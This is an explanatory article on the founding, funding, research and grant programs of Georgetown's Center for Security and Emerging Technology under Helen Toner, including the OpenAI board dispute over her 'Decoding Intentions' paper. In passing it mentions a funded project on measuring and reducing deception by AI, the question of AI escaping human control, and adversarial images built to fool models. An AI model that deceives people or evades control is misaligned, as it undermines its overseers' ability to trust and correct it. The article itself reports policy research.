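# Helen Toner and the building of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology

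## Setting up the center in 2019

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a policy research group within Georgetown University's Walsh School of Foreign Service in Washington. It opened in January 2019 to study how new technologies, especially artificial intelligence, affect national and international security, and to advise US officials on how to respond. Open Philanthropy, a foundation renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, paid for the launch. The first director was Jason Matheny, who had run the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA. Helen Toner joined the founding team as head of strategy and has led the center since September 2025.

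Toner is an Australian who studied chemical engineering and languages at the University of Melbourne. According to her Georgetown University staff profile, *Helen Toner*, she worked at Open Philanthropy as a senior research analyst, and her job there included advising officials and funders on AI policy. She then spent nine months of 2018 in Beijing, learning Mandarin and studying Chinese AI as an affiliate of Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI. When she joined CSET, she was in her mid-twenties and had never worked in the US government. Many people know her for her later vote, as an OpenAI board member in November 2023, to remove its chief executive, Sam Altman.

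In *Helen Toner on the new 30-person research group in DC* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), an interview for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Toner said she felt "in no way qualified to call myself an expert on China". She was also still applying for a green card, and the security clearances relevant to her work required US citizenship. She expected her time in Beijing to count against her if she ever applied for a clearance.

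### Three conditions

Planning for the center began before it opened. Dewey Murdick, its second director, mentions "early planning sessions in 2018" in CSET's *2024 Annual Report* (2025). Toner told Wiblin in mid-2019 that she had spent the past six to nine months setting up the center, which suggests she started around the end of 2018.

Wiblin asked how CSET had got off the ground when so many people have ideas for research institutes. Toner gave three reasons, starting with demand in Washington. She said officials have to react to many subjects at once, and when a technical one like AI comes up, they struggle to tell good analysis from "oversimplified cliches". Not everyone saw that demand. In ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET*, she told the newsletter's host, Jordan Schneider, that people who heard about a whole organization for this subject had asked whether that meant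 four people.

Her second condition was that Matheny could lead it. He knew AI and other technologies well, had a network in government, and understood how Washington worked. The third was Georgetown. The university had a respected name in security studies, experts on campus and connections to decision-makers, and the dean of the School of Foreign Service wanted the project to succeed. Toner thought the affiliation also helped with hiring, because it reassured people who were taking a chance on a group still working out what it was doing.

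She doesn't list money, which is odd for a center that opened with $55 million. Wiblin had already brought up the grant, calling it Open Philanthropy's largest to date (he also disclosed that the foundation supported 80,000 Hours), so she may have thought she didn't need to mention it. Her first two conditions are also much the same as the funder's reasons for making the grant.

### The founding grant

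Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* explains those reasons at length. CSET staff reviewed the text before publication, so it is more an agreed account than an outside assessment. The grant was $55 million over five years. Luke Muehlhauser, not Toner, investigated it for Open Philanthropy.

The foundation reasoned that if AI research kept moving fast, calls for government action would become more frequent. Large funding decisions or new rules could then do a lot of good or a lot of harm, depending on details that nobody could foresee in 2019. The foundation therefore thought it made sense to pay for a standing source of good advice before anyone knew which policies to recommend.

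Open Philanthropy also had a more specific worry. It agreed with *Technology Roulette*, a report by former Navy Secretary Richard Danzig, that national security officials often focus on technological superiority and mistake it for security. Superiority does not prevent accidents or deal with "emergent effects", Danzig's term for results that arise from a whole system but not from any single part, such as an arms race or pressure to strike first before losing the ability to strike at all. The foundation hoped policymakers would take such dangers seriously. In August 2017, while working at Open Philanthropy, Toner had recommended a $260,000 grant to support a manuscript by Danzig on the risks of advanced technologies.

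The funder was open about having a more specific goal than keeping officials well briefed. Open Philanthropy's later overview, *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, gives its CSET grants as an example of paying for better advice on issues likely to affect "transformative AI outcomes", including great-power technology competition.

CSET's stated goals were more ordinary:

- assess technology developments around the world, particularly in countries of interest to US policymakers;
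- write reports and give briefings with practical policy options;
- prepare staff, students and faculty for key roles in the policy community.

Open Philanthropy also listed the grant's risks. It might be too early to give useful advice on advanced AI, whose risks and benefits were still speculative and poorly understood. By drawing attention to AI and security, CSET might prompt regulation too soon, and the foundation thought heavy government involvement could be harmful at that stage. New organizations also run into problems that nobody anticipates. The case for the grant depended on Matheny, and the foundation wrote that it "would need to reconsider" its support if he left. It still called the grant an excellent bet under its "hits-based" approach, in which it accepts many failures for the sake of a few large successes.

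### After Matheny

Matheny left CSET in March 2021, after a little over two years, to join the Biden White House. Murdick, CSET's founding director of data science, took over. Matheny held senior White House posts in technology and national security until June 2022 and now runs the RAND Corporation.

Open Philanthropy had added $8 million in January 2021, but Matheny was still in charge then, so that grant is weak evidence about the risk the foundation had named. The August 2021 grant is better evidence because it came after he left. Open Philanthropy recommended another $38.92 million over three years, or about $13 million a year, compared with $11 million a year under the founding grant, which still had more than two years left to run. CSET announced the new agreement as $42 million and put its total funding for 2019 to 2025 at more than $100 million. By the foundation's figures, its three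 grants alone total $101.92 million.

It is harder to know whether the foundation reconsidered before paying. Its notice of the August grant runs to a few lines and mentions neither Matheny nor Murdick. Murdick told The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper, that the first grant was "basically a risk" and this one was "validation funding". He had an interest in seeing it that way, but he could also point to the center's more than 50 full-time staff and over 120 reports.

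Two other things probably made Matheny's departure less damaging. His successor came from the team he had hired, so the center did not have to adjust to an outsider. His move to the White House also fit the center's aim of preparing people for key policy roles. By that August, CSET counted former staff at the National Security Council, the White House science office and Congress. Judging by the money, I think Matheny was close to indispensable for starting CSET and much less so for keeping it going.

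### Who made the center

Schneider went further on ChinaTalk, telling Toner his theory that CSET "only exists because of Jason Matheny". He argued that the funders weren't paying attention to the security risks of China's AI growth, and that it took someone they trusted to change that. Toner neither accepted nor disputed this, and moved on to how AI people used to talk about a race with China.

The written record mostly supports Schneider. In the founding grant document, Matheny "assembled" the team, and only his departure would have put the money in question. Toner is listed third among the team members, as "Director of Strategy and Plans". Her colleagues included people with long careers in or near government: Murdick, from the Department of Homeland Security and IARPA; William Hannas, formerly the CIA's main open-source analyst of Chinese science and technology; James Baker, a former chief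 judge of the military appeals court; and Michael Sulmeyer, who had worked on cyber policy at the Pentagon. Tessa Baker ran operations, and Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown scholar of cybersecurity, was a faculty fellow. Toner was the only one of them who came from the funder.

That last fact counts a little against the strong form of Schneider's theory. Open Philanthropy already had an analyst interested in AI and national security, and it had already funded work on technological risk in that field. It may not have been paying attention to China, but it was already interested in the wider subject.

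Toner's own account does not make her the originator either. She told Wiblin and Harris that she was in Beijing, "in learn and explore mode", when she heard about the chance to work with Matheny at Georgetown, which sounds as if she joined a plan already under way. In the same interview she said "we were able to find Georgetown" as a home, and in CSET's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) she wrote "when we founded CSET". "We" is fair for a member of the founding team, but it doesn't show who did what. Elsewhere in the report, CSET describes her role more carefully, saying she "helped found" the center, and the evidence supports that description.

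Joel Hellman, the dean of the School of Foreign Service, called Toner "instrumental in building CSET from the ground up" in the center's September 2025 announcement of her appointment as interim executive director. He was dean during CSET's early years and presumably saw the work up close, but such announcements normally praise the appointee.

Toner spent the first months on setup. She also spoke for the center in public, including in mid-2019 before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress. She acknowledged taking her answers from colleagues' draft reports. CSET credits her with helping to define its long-term priorities and, later, with leading a multimillion-dollar program of technical grants. Between 2019 and 2021 she also earned a master's degree in security studies at Georgetown. None of these accounts credits her alone with a particular founding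 decision, such as the choice of host or of the first hires. The grant program is the first large project they describe her as leading.

### The funder's influence

CSET's heavy dependence on one foundation drew criticism of both the foundation and CSET. In October 2023, Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks (*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*). The network was accused of pushing fears of an AI apocalypse to the top of the agenda, crowding out other concerns and possibly helping the big AI companies tied to it. Lazzaro (2023), summarizing the report for Fortune, called the influence covert.

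One critic in that report, the AI researcher Deborah Raji, objected to the idea of licensing AI developers. She argued that only some companies could meet the requirements, so licensing would entrench those already on top. The New American, a conservative magazine that relayed the story, also quoted a response from the foundation's spokesman, Mike Levine. He said that Open Philanthropy was separate from Horizon, the organization running the fellowship, and denied that Open Philanthropy had a say in choosing or placing the fellows. In 2019 the foundation had worried that CSET might bring on regulation too early, but four years later its critics were accusing it of pushing for strict rules.

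The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) makes the clearest case against CSET in particular. While in the White House, Matheny brought in Buchanan, by then director of CSET's project on AI and cybersecurity, under a law that lets agencies borrow staff from universities. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed the university. Buchanan then helped design the limits on advanced chip exports to China, which the AI company Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, had been a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in early 2021. Senator Ted Cruz had complained about such arrangements in 2024, writing that AI fellows might be shaping policy "to benefit their organizations' funders and not the American people".

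Buchanan replied that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He added that President Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The Washington Examiner conceded that ties to CSET do not show that the center or its donors dictated anyone's views, since donors often back people who already agree with them.

An interest in Anthropic's fortunes, the narrow charge against CSET, cannot explain the center's launch funding or its early work on chip export controls. Open Philanthropy paid for the launch two years before Anthropic's first funding round, and by Schneider's account CSET was writing about the controls in 2020. The August 2021 grant came after Moskovitz's investment, so its timing does not rule out such an interest, but nothing in the Examiner's documents links the grant to Anthropic.

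The broader complaint, that a single wealthy donor decided which subject would get a large, well-connected staff in Washington, is harder to answer. CSET's *Funding Policy* addresses part of it, saying that policymakers' questions and the center's own researchers set the agenda, that the center does not lobby, and that employees must disclose outside interests, which it reviews twice a year. In a 2025 CSET question-and-answer, Toner added that the center has no house view and lets its researchers disagree. These are sensible protections against a donor who wants a particular finding, but they do less about a donor's choice of field. Open Philanthropy never hid that it had chosen this one for its own reasons.

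Other money came in more slowly. The Hewlett Foundation committed $5 million over five years to the project on AI and cybersecurity, and in October 2024 it granted another $275,000 for the center as a whole. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation gave $250,000 and then $500,000. CSET still lists Open Philanthropy as the only donor to have given more than $10 million in total, with the Musk Foundation and Google.org, Google's charitable arm, among those in the band below.

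Open Philanthropy does not appear under either name on CSET's list of gifts made in 2025. The top donors on the list are Google.org and an individual, Craig Falls, who each gave at least $1 million. Apple and the chipmaker Nvidia are further down, with Nvidia giving less than $15,000. CSET now gets some of its money from firms with a direct stake in two subjects it studies, AI companies and chip controls.

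## Choosing the research and getting it used

CSET planned to spend its first couple of years almost entirely on AI. Toner told Wiblin and Harris that the staff had looked for a technology that people in Washington wanted to hear more about and that was likely to have big effects within a few years. They considered biotechnology, but she thought the Center for Health Security at Johns Hopkins University was already doing excellent work on it. Quantum computing and hypersonic weapons (very fast missiles of great interest to the US military) were possible subjects for later. She said AI might also "do a bit of a blockchain" and stop mattering, in which case the center could switch to another subject.

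Many of the topics within AI came from conversations with policymakers, though CSET's researchers chose the framing and the exact question. In 2019 policymakers mostly wanted to know about competition with China. Toner explained why in the Future of Life Institute's *Beyond the Arms Race Narrative*, a podcast she recorded that year with a CSET colleague, Elsa Kania. US defense thinking had shifted from terrorism to rival powers, chiefly China and Russia. She found some of the resulting alarm farcical. China had written its 2017 AI plan partly in response to one from the Obama administration, and people in Washington then worried that China had a strategy and the US did not.

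Taking topics from officials makes it more likely that someone will use the answers, but it also ties researchers to what officials already worry about. Toner told Wiblin that she would like to study how AI might change warfare beyond autonomous weapons, but that CSET hadn't started. On weekends she read about machines capable of general reasoning. The funder had "transformative AI" in mind, but CSET's head of strategy said the subject wasn't "in our wheelhouse", because the center wanted to inform decisions coming up soon.

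### Two teams

CSET split its researchers into an analysis team and a data team. The analysis team's research fellows, most of them early in their careers, each led a project for several months. The data team gathered published AI papers, investment records, job postings and résumés. Toner hypothesized that intelligence agencies had overlooked much of this material because it was openly available. Two outside fellows who worked at leading AI labs checked drafts for silly mistakes.

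Much of the data team's work is unglamorous. One long-running problem is entity resolution, or working out which names in a huge body of text refer to the same organization. On ChinaTalk, Toner gave the example of "Google London" and "DeepMind", which both belong under Google. If analysts get this wrong, they miscount what each organization publishes, invests or sells.

A project was supposed to end in a long report with a shorter companion, such as an op-ed. The report gave staff "a good excuse to get in touch with people" in government and offer a briefing. CSET also answered quick questions from particular agencies. Toner thought officials rarely had time to work out their options in detail, so she expected a list of specific, workable changes to be worth more to them than brilliant new ideas.

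The center's second main goal was to train people for government. Toner wanted more people who understood machine learning and could also talk to an undersecretary of defense about that official's daily problems. She hoped research fellows would later take government jobs. The best-known moves into government were by more senior staff, Matheny and Buchanan, who went to the Biden White House.

### From AI talent to visa rules

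Skilled people are a major input to AI progress, and many officials were asking how well the US and China were attracting them and what would help. One of the first big projects addressed these questions. The team collected figures on where AI students and researchers were and how they moved between countries. One fellow reviewed the conditions attached to each visa and the routes from student status to permanent residence.

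Toner's testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission in June 2019 included a chart of where patent holders move. Reading it by eye for Wiblin, she estimated that China lost a net 50,000 or so inventors a year and that the US gained a net 190,000 or so. She acknowledged that inventors aren't the same as AI researchers, for whom she had no such chart, but guessed that the pattern would be similar. She concluded that the US would keep its lead in talent unless it threw that lead away.

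The chart supports the claim that people want to come to the US. It doesn't show how many of them the visa rules turn away, so the case for changing those rules depended more on the fellow's detailed work.

A specialist had warned Toner that any immigration bill in Congress would grow into comprehensive reform, which nobody wanted to take on, so CSET looked for changes that agencies or the president could make without Congress. Its early recommendations included adjusting the H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers, and the green card process. It also recommended changing how the organizations that screen applicants spend their money.

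Toner described the recommendations before CSET had published them in full, so her account can't show whether anyone adopted them. Avoiding Congress also means that a later administration can use the same executive powers to do the opposite. In mid-2025, according to CSET, she commented in WIRED on the government's plans to aggressively revoke Chinese students' visas.

### What the Chinese military buys

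China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), publishes many of its purchasing notices, and CSET has based several studies on them. One of them, *Harnessed Lightning*, examined nearly 350 AI-related equipment contracts that the PLA and state-owned defense companies awarded in 2020. It found that the PLA was working on autonomous vehicles and surveillance under the sea, where the US has traditionally had a significant advantage. The PLA was also investing in ways to jam and blind American sensors and networks.

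Of the seven kinds of purchase in the same contracts, command-and-control systems and automated targeting software were the least common, and most of those systems seemed designed to help people decide rather than replace them. The contracts gave little support to the idea that China was focused on lethal autonomous weapons or automated nuclear launch, though public contracts can't rule out secret programs. According to CSET's *Military-Civil Fusion*, the study also named the main suppliers and pointed out gaps in US export controls. Toner later co-wrote a comparison of what the US and Chinese militaries had bought between April and November 2020.

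The next contracts study was much larger. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, asked how far the PLA was drawing on civilian companies and universities for AI. In 2,857 award notices from 2023 and 2024, they counted 1,560 organizations that had won at least one contract. They gathered public information on the 338 that had won two or more and sorted them into state-owned enterprises, research institutions and "nontraditional vendors". Toner told ChinaTalk that the team had used language models to read the contracts, and that CSET was testing when an expensive model was worth using over a lighter, faster one.

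The established defense sector still led, but the nontraditional vendors won 764 contracts, according to Army Recognition's *How civilian tech is powering China's army to rival the US*. US restrictions on only the big state defense firms would therefore miss a good part of the supply. Restricting everyone else is harder, and the researchers weren't optimistic about it. In CSET's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*, McFaul took the range of technologies as a sign that the US has limited ability to constrain China's military modernization. Bresnick said there was momentum toward "the sledgehammer approach because it's easy".

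The method works better for regular suppliers than for occasional ones, since the close analysis left out the 1,222 organizations with a single contract. An award also shows what the PLA agreed to buy, but not whether the product works. *China's Military AI Wish List*, a companion study by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, examined the stage before awards, using thousands of requests for proposals from the same two years. In these requests, which are better evidence of its ambitions than of its capabilities, the PLA asked for AI in every domain of warfare, including tools to support commanders' decisions and to merge data from many sensors.

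### Claims of influence

Toner's most specific claim of influence is about outbound investment controls, which limit American investment in foreign technology companies. She told ChinaTalk that CSET "worked closely with the Biden administration" while officials were considering them. CSET's staff asked how the government would implement the controls and whether it had the information to do so. In 2023 President Biden issued an executive order restricting US private equity and venture capital investment in Chinese technology.

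CSET knew the subject. Its testimony to the US-China commission, *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition*, covered investment trends in Chinese AI and assessed the effects of the order. But that testimony came after the order, and on ChinaTalk Toner didn't name any part of the policy that CSET's questions had changed. Her account is plausible, but it comes from the head of the organization whose usefulness it describes.

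The evidence is firmer for Buchanan's part in the chip export limits, but it concerns what someone from CSET did in office and doesn't show that a CSET study persuaded anyone. It might suggest that the center has had more effect by supplying people than by writing reports, though the comparison isn't quite fair because appointments leave a public record and a good briefing usually doesn't.

Toner also said that other think tanks had adopted parts of CSET's model, and took this as proof that it works. She cited RAND's large effort on technology and security, and the translations and data visualizations at the Center for Strategic and International Studies. RAND is a weak example, since Matheny now runs it and could have brought the approach with him.

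### AI as a "widget"

The June 2019 hearing gave Toner an early chance to present her view of AI policy. She told Wiblin afterwards that government bodies often think of AI as they would a particular rocket or aircraft, which a country can keep to itself. She said the commissioners would make mistakes if they treated it as "a widget that they need to lock safely within the US's borders".

She argued that researchers share almost all their advances online and that companies give away the software they use to build AI. AI also has so many civilian uses that researchers would never accept it as a military secret. Restrictions, she said, would fail to contain the technology and would push some of the best people to leave the US, which would then fall behind. She suggested replacing "AI" with "advanced statistics" in a sentence to see if it still makes sense, a test she borrowed from the law professor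 Ryan Calo.

The commissioners also asked about China's repression of the Uighurs in Xinjiang. Air Force Times' *Will China leapfrog the US in AI* (2019) reported that Toner said the cause was "not AI" but the Chinese government's willingness to carry it out, so any US response should condemn or sanction the repression itself, with technology only a small part of that response. Kania, testifying at the same hearing, disagreed and said surveillance technology was central to the repression. If Kania is right, restricting sales of surveillance equipment could matter a good deal, but if Toner is right, it would do little for the victims.

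CSET's later work on chips seems to be in tension with Toner's testimony. In 2019 Wiblin summed up her message as "Don't put on export controls and things like that", and she agreed. By 2020 the center was writing about export controls on semiconductors. In later work on Huawei, the Chinese technology company, CSET researchers found that US controls were probably hindering production of its newest AI chip, the Ascend 910B. A 2023 CSET newsletter described the goal of that October's export rules as cutting off China's access to the chips needed for high-end AI.

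Most of this conflict is only apparent. Toner's argument was about ideas, software and researchers, which cross borders easily, whereas chips are physical goods that customs officers can count and stop. CSET's *Technology, Trade, and Military-Civil Fusion* summarizes her testimony as warning of the costs of measures "that are not highly targeted", which does not rule out highly targeted ones. Finding that a control slows Huawei down is also not the same as recommending it.

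Chip controls are still in some tension with Toner's message, because they try to hold back a rival's AI in general by restricting one thing it depends on. Toner was right that AI as a whole is nothing like a rocket, but advanced AI needs chips, which are rather like one. She left that out when she explained her message to Wiblin.

### Writing about accidents and safety

Toner also argued in 2019 that machine learning was too unreliable for the battlefield. She told Wiblin that the systems were brittle and easy to fool, and did "unpredictable things for confusing reasons". CSET addressed this problem in one of its first sets of recommendations, advising the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop a national test bed for AI products and set technical standards for safety and reliability.

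She continued the argument in her own papers. In a 2020 article, she and the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt called machine learning "a risky choice" for high-stakes settings. In a 2021 policy brief on AI accidents, she used trends in new AI systems and older technologies to argue that malfunctions would do more damage as machine learning spread.

That year she also began co-writing a series that explains concepts in AI safety to people outside the field. It treats AI safety as a branch of machine learning research that studies why systems behave in ways their designers didn't intend and how to prevent it. The fifth paper, from June 2024, is about uncertainty and how to get a system to indicate reliably when it is likely to be wrong. In another brief, the writers used CSET's Map of Science, which tracks research literature, to see how work on safety was developing. These papers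 suited CSET's readers because officials could use them without holding any view on whether AI might one day escape human control.

After ChatGPT came out in late 2022, Toner also wrote a short explainer on three terms that people often used interchangeably. "Generative AI" covers systems that produce text, images or other content. A "large language model" works with language, and a "foundation model" is a general system that developers can adapt to many tasks. The categories overlap, and a rule written for one can easily miss systems in another or cover more than its drafters intended. In March 2024, CSET published a three-part series on how language models work, also on her list.

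### "Decoding Intentions"

Toner joined OpenAI's board in 2021 and kept her job at CSET. In October 2023 the center published "Decoding Intentions", a paper she had written with Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels about how governments and companies can make their intentions on AI believable. The writers proposed costly signals: statements or actions for which the sender pays a price, in money, reputation or politics, if it fails to follow through. A promise that costs nothing to break tells others very little, because an insincere sender can make it just as easily. In its summary, CSET distinguished four kinds:

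- tying hands, or making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to abandon, such as a pledge to test AI models;
- sunk costs, which the sender accepts from the start, as when a government builds expensive testing facilities;
- installment costs, which continue into the future, such as long-term verification of AI systems;
- reducible costs, which the sender pays up front but can recover over time depending on what it does, such as investment in AI models that people can interpret.

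Toner and her co-writers applied the idea to military AI, to US government promises about democratic values, and to companies releasing language models. They also warned that signals can have unintended effects. Promoting "democratic AI", for example, might alienate US partners who don't share those values, or expose the US to charges of hypocrisy.

The section on companies caused the trouble, because an OpenAI director had put her name to a paper that criticized her company's best-known product and praised a competitor. The writers credited both OpenAI and Anthropic with going beyond public statements. OpenAI had published a "system card" with GPT-4, describing the model's risks and testing. Anthropic had held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company released something similar, giving up possible revenue. But the writers linked the launch of ChatGPT to "frantic corner-cutting" and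 credited Anthropic with a willingness to avoid it. They also raised the possibility that ChatGPT had set off a "race to the bottom" on safety, as The Decoder noted in *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*.

Altman confronted her, saying she had harmed OpenAI by criticizing it so publicly, according to *The OpenAI Board Member Who Clashed With Sam Altman Shares Her Side*, a Wall Street Journal interview syndicated in Kanebridge News. Futurism, citing the New York Times, described an email in which he said the paper had put the company at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating it over a data breach. That is a reasonable worry for a chief executive, since a regulator could quote a director's published criticism against the company.

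Toner told the board she wished she had phrased things better, which was a real concession. She also explained that she had been writing for academics and hadn't expected a wider audience, but that fits poorly with CSET's practice of writing for policymakers. The center turned this paper into a one-page handout, CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions*. Daniels also discussed clear signals in AI policy in a magazine op-ed that December, listed as CSET's *Costly signaling* (2023). In her defense, the handout names neither company, so an official who read only that would not have seen the passage.

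Altman's next actions became part of the case for firing him. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that he had approached other directors to try to get Toner removed and left one with a misleading impression that another wanted her gone. In a 2024 interview, summarized in *OpenAI Helen Toner Speaks*, Toner said he had lied to the other directors. Tasha McCauley, another director at the time, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI about a pattern of Altman misleading the board. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, a 2026 trial report, gives the example of Altman making a false statement to a fellow director about McCauley's intentions toward Toner.

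This fight may not have been mainly about the paper. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, quoted by Willison (2023), called the paper a pretext. On this view, removing Toner would have given Altman a temporary majority, which he could have made permanent by appointing friendly directors. Gwern's theory explains why a few pages in a policy paper led to a campaign against a director, but it depends on a guess about Altman's motives.

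Even before Altman complained, any paper Toner wrote about AI companies was open to suspicion because she sat on OpenAI's board. Praise for OpenAI would have looked like loyalty, and praise for Anthropic drew suspicion because CSET's main funder had personal and financial links to that company. Under CSET's policy, employees disclose outside interests, which can alert managers to such conflicts but can't remove them. The board seat doesn't seem to have softened the paper Altman complained about, since it criticized OpenAI. CSET's reputation still suffered. When the OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla attacked the directors who had fired Altman, he cited Toner's title at the center as the kind that gives people "a false sense of understanding" of how companies innovate.

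## Giving grants to outside technical teams

CSET's in-house teams mostly work with documents and data, but finding out whether an AI system is reliable enough to trust requires building and testing models. The center therefore funds outside technical teams through its Foundational Research Grants program (FRG) to study questions that bear on AI and national security over the long term. CSET lists Toner as the program's director, with support from Andrea Guerrero. Toner still held that role in July 2026, when she was also running the center.

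The program has four areas of interest:

- AI assurance: whether, and how soon, anyone will have good methods for showing that general-purpose AI systems are safe enough to use;
- outside scrutiny: technical tools that let outsiders check a company's private AI system without exposing personal data or trade secrets;
- frontier AI: the risks of general-purpose systems at or just beyond the current cutting edge, and how to regulate them;
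- security and nonproliferation: ways for developers to stop unauthorized people from getting hold of their systems or using them.

### The 2023 call on assurance

FRG was still new when it asked for research ideas on assurance in mid-2023. CSET's *Call for research ideas* uses "assurance" broadly to mean producing evidence that a machine learning system is safe enough for its intended use. Engineers have ways of doing this for ordinary software and for autonomous machines with one task in a known environment, which they can test thoroughly. A chatbot has neither a single task nor a known environment, and CSET saw no established method for large models in such open-ended use.

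The call was meant to help officials judge whether there was a clear path to using these systems where mistakes could be deadly, or whether governments should assume that this would be unwise for the foreseeable future. Toner had been warning since 2019 that machine learning was too unreliable for the battlefield, and FRG was now offering to fund research into how long that would remain true.

The program told applicants it suspected that small, specialized AI components are much easier to assure than large general-purpose models. Applicants could argue that this gap would last, that modest changes to existing methods would close it, that closing it would take new methods, or that it didn't exist. Another suggested topic was whether familiar faults, such as chatbots making things up, were the "hiccups" of a young technology or permanent weaknesses. Applicants could also compare the AI systems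 of 10 or 20 years from now with today's standards for safety-critical equipment.

FRG was less likely to fund projects aimed at improving scores on an existing safety benchmark. Teams proposing such projects, or work on narrow kinds of model, had to connect them to an argument about general-purpose systems. The word limits reflected this priority, giving applicants up to 300 words for the project's relevance to the call and up to 200 each for their goals and approach.

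Selection took 18 weeks from the first deadline:

- by August 1, applicants sent an idea of one or two pages with a rough cost;
- by September 12, those FRG liked had one to three informal calls with its leadership to develop the idea;
- by October 24, they sent a proposal of four to six pages, with milestones and a budget;
- by December 5, reviewers chose the winners on relevance and technical merit.

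Each project could receive up to $750,000 over 6 to 24 months, with at most 10% for overheads. The application process required little work from researchers whose ideas didn't fit, and it let FRG staff steer the others toward the policy question before they wrote a full proposal. This gave the staff a good deal of influence over the research.

Project leaders had to work at a university or a nonprofit research organization. That rule kept the grants from going to AI companies, which avoided a possible conflict of interest, since Toner was on OpenAI's board that summer.

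### The 2024 call on model releases

FRG's 2023 call had mostly sought a forecast, but a year later its request was more practical. Companies were already releasing general-purpose models to the public, whether or not anyone could assure them. In CSET's 2024 *Call for Research Ideas*, FRG asked for new tools and frameworks to help developers and outside observers judge how to release a cutting-edge model responsibly. It said it did not simply want commentary on how companies release models.

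CSET thought the public debate had become too simple, with people arguing over whether a model should be "open", meaning that anyone can download its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or "closed". Developers also have to decide how to assess risks before release, how to watch for abuse afterwards and what to tell others. Companies such as Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic were mostly answering these questions in private, so policymakers had trouble forming their own views. This is a good reason to fund outside teams, because a company's own researchers can't easily supply independent tools for judging the company.

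FRG suggested three kinds of project. The first was assessing risk before release. Some companies had adopted "responsible scaling policies", which tie a model's safeguards to how dangerous its abilities are. None of those companies planned to publish their models' weights, so their policies didn't cover when doing so was responsible, and FRG wanted someone to fill that gap. The second was finding options between open and closed models, such as letting auditors examine a model remotely or making it hard to retrain for harmful purposes. The third was monitoring models after release. CSET doubted the common assumptions that this problem was solved for closed models and hopeless for open ones.

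The maximum grant stayed at $750,000, but FRG said it was very open to giving much smaller grants for short projects, such as position papers, and it welcomed non-technical analysis. Selection took about 13 weeks, from July 3 to October 4. FRG shortened the process by roughly halving the period for informal calls and cutting two weeks from the final review. Applicants still had six weeks to write their proposals.

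### Who received grants

CSET names nine grantees, though it introduces them with the word "include", so there may be others.

| Grantee | Subject of the grant |
|---|---|
| Anthony Corso and Mykel Kochenderfer, Stanford University | Progress and outlook for the reliability of AI systems |
| Python Software Foundation | Better reporting of security incidents on the Python Package Index |
| OpenMined | Support for the Christchurch Call Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes |
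| Center for AI Safety | Measuring and reducing deception by AI |
| Peter Henderson, Princeton University | Safety of different ways to release a model |
| Tim G. J. Rudner, New York University | Measuring uncertainty in large language models |
| Percy Liang and Daniel Ho, Stanford University | What access auditors need to examine frontier models properly |
| Partnership on AI | A framework for monitoring AI agents after release |
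| Jessica Newman, Deepika Raman and Anthony Barrett, UC Berkeley | Defining intolerable risk thresholds for frontier AI |

CSET doesn't say which grants came from which call. The Princeton, Berkeley and Partnership on AI projects closely fit the 2024 call, and Rudner's fits the one before it. Liang and Ho's subject belongs under outside scrutiny. Research on it could help lawmakers who want to require audits decide whether auditors need to see inside a model or only send it questions. The wrong choice could make the audits worthless or expose a company's secrets for no benefit.

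The Python grant fits the program least well. The Python Package Index is a public repository of software written in Python, the main programming language of AI research, and attackers sometimes plant harmful code there. Better incident reporting makes everyone who downloads from the index a little safer, including AI developers. But the grant improves shared infrastructure, and it is hard to see which long-term policy question it would answer.

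### Measuring reliability at Stanford

*A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (Corso, Karamadian and colleagues, 2023) tested more than 500 image-recognition models. Kochenderfer was a coauthor, and the subject matches the grant that he and Corso received, so FRG probably helped pay for the study. If it did, the program was funding projects before its 2023 call closed, because the paper came out in July 2023.

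The team used three tasks, which involved wildlife photographs, tissue slides and satellite images. They scored each model from 0 to 1 on five properties:

- accuracy on new images of the kind it had trained on;
- how much of that accuracy remained when conditions changed, for example when the photographs came from a different place;
- how much remained when an attacker made small changes to an image in order to fool the model;
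- calibration, or how well the model's confidence matched how often it was right;
- the ability to flag images that had nothing to do with its task.

A model that got 80% of familiar images right and 60% of unfamiliar ones would score 0.75 on the second property. On calibration, a model choosing between two answers would score 0 if it was right half the time but always completely confident. The overall reliability score was the plain average of all five.

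The main finding was that the five scores were largely independent. A model's accuracy was a poor guide to whether it would resist an attack or recognize an input it wasn't built for. This is useful for officials buying AI systems, because accuracy is what sellers are most likely to advertise.

Some methods improved several properties at once. On the wildlife task, starting from a model already trained on a large, general set of images raised the overall score by more than 0.1. Combining the answers of several models helped with nearly everything except flagging irrelevant images, though using five models was little better than using four. Training a model on deliberately misleading images made it much harder to fool, but the training took about ten times as long and slightly reduced ordinary accuracy.

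The team set no minimum score for reliability, because the acceptable failure rate depends on how a model is used. Aviation can require failure rates as low as one in a billion per flight hour, while doctors tolerate far more failures when the alternative is also risky. Without a minimum, an official can use the scores to see which of two models is more reliable, but not whether either is fit for a particular job. Each model also did only one narrow task, so the study is of limited help with the general-purpose systems that FRG asked about in its 2023 call.

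### Setting limits at Berkeley

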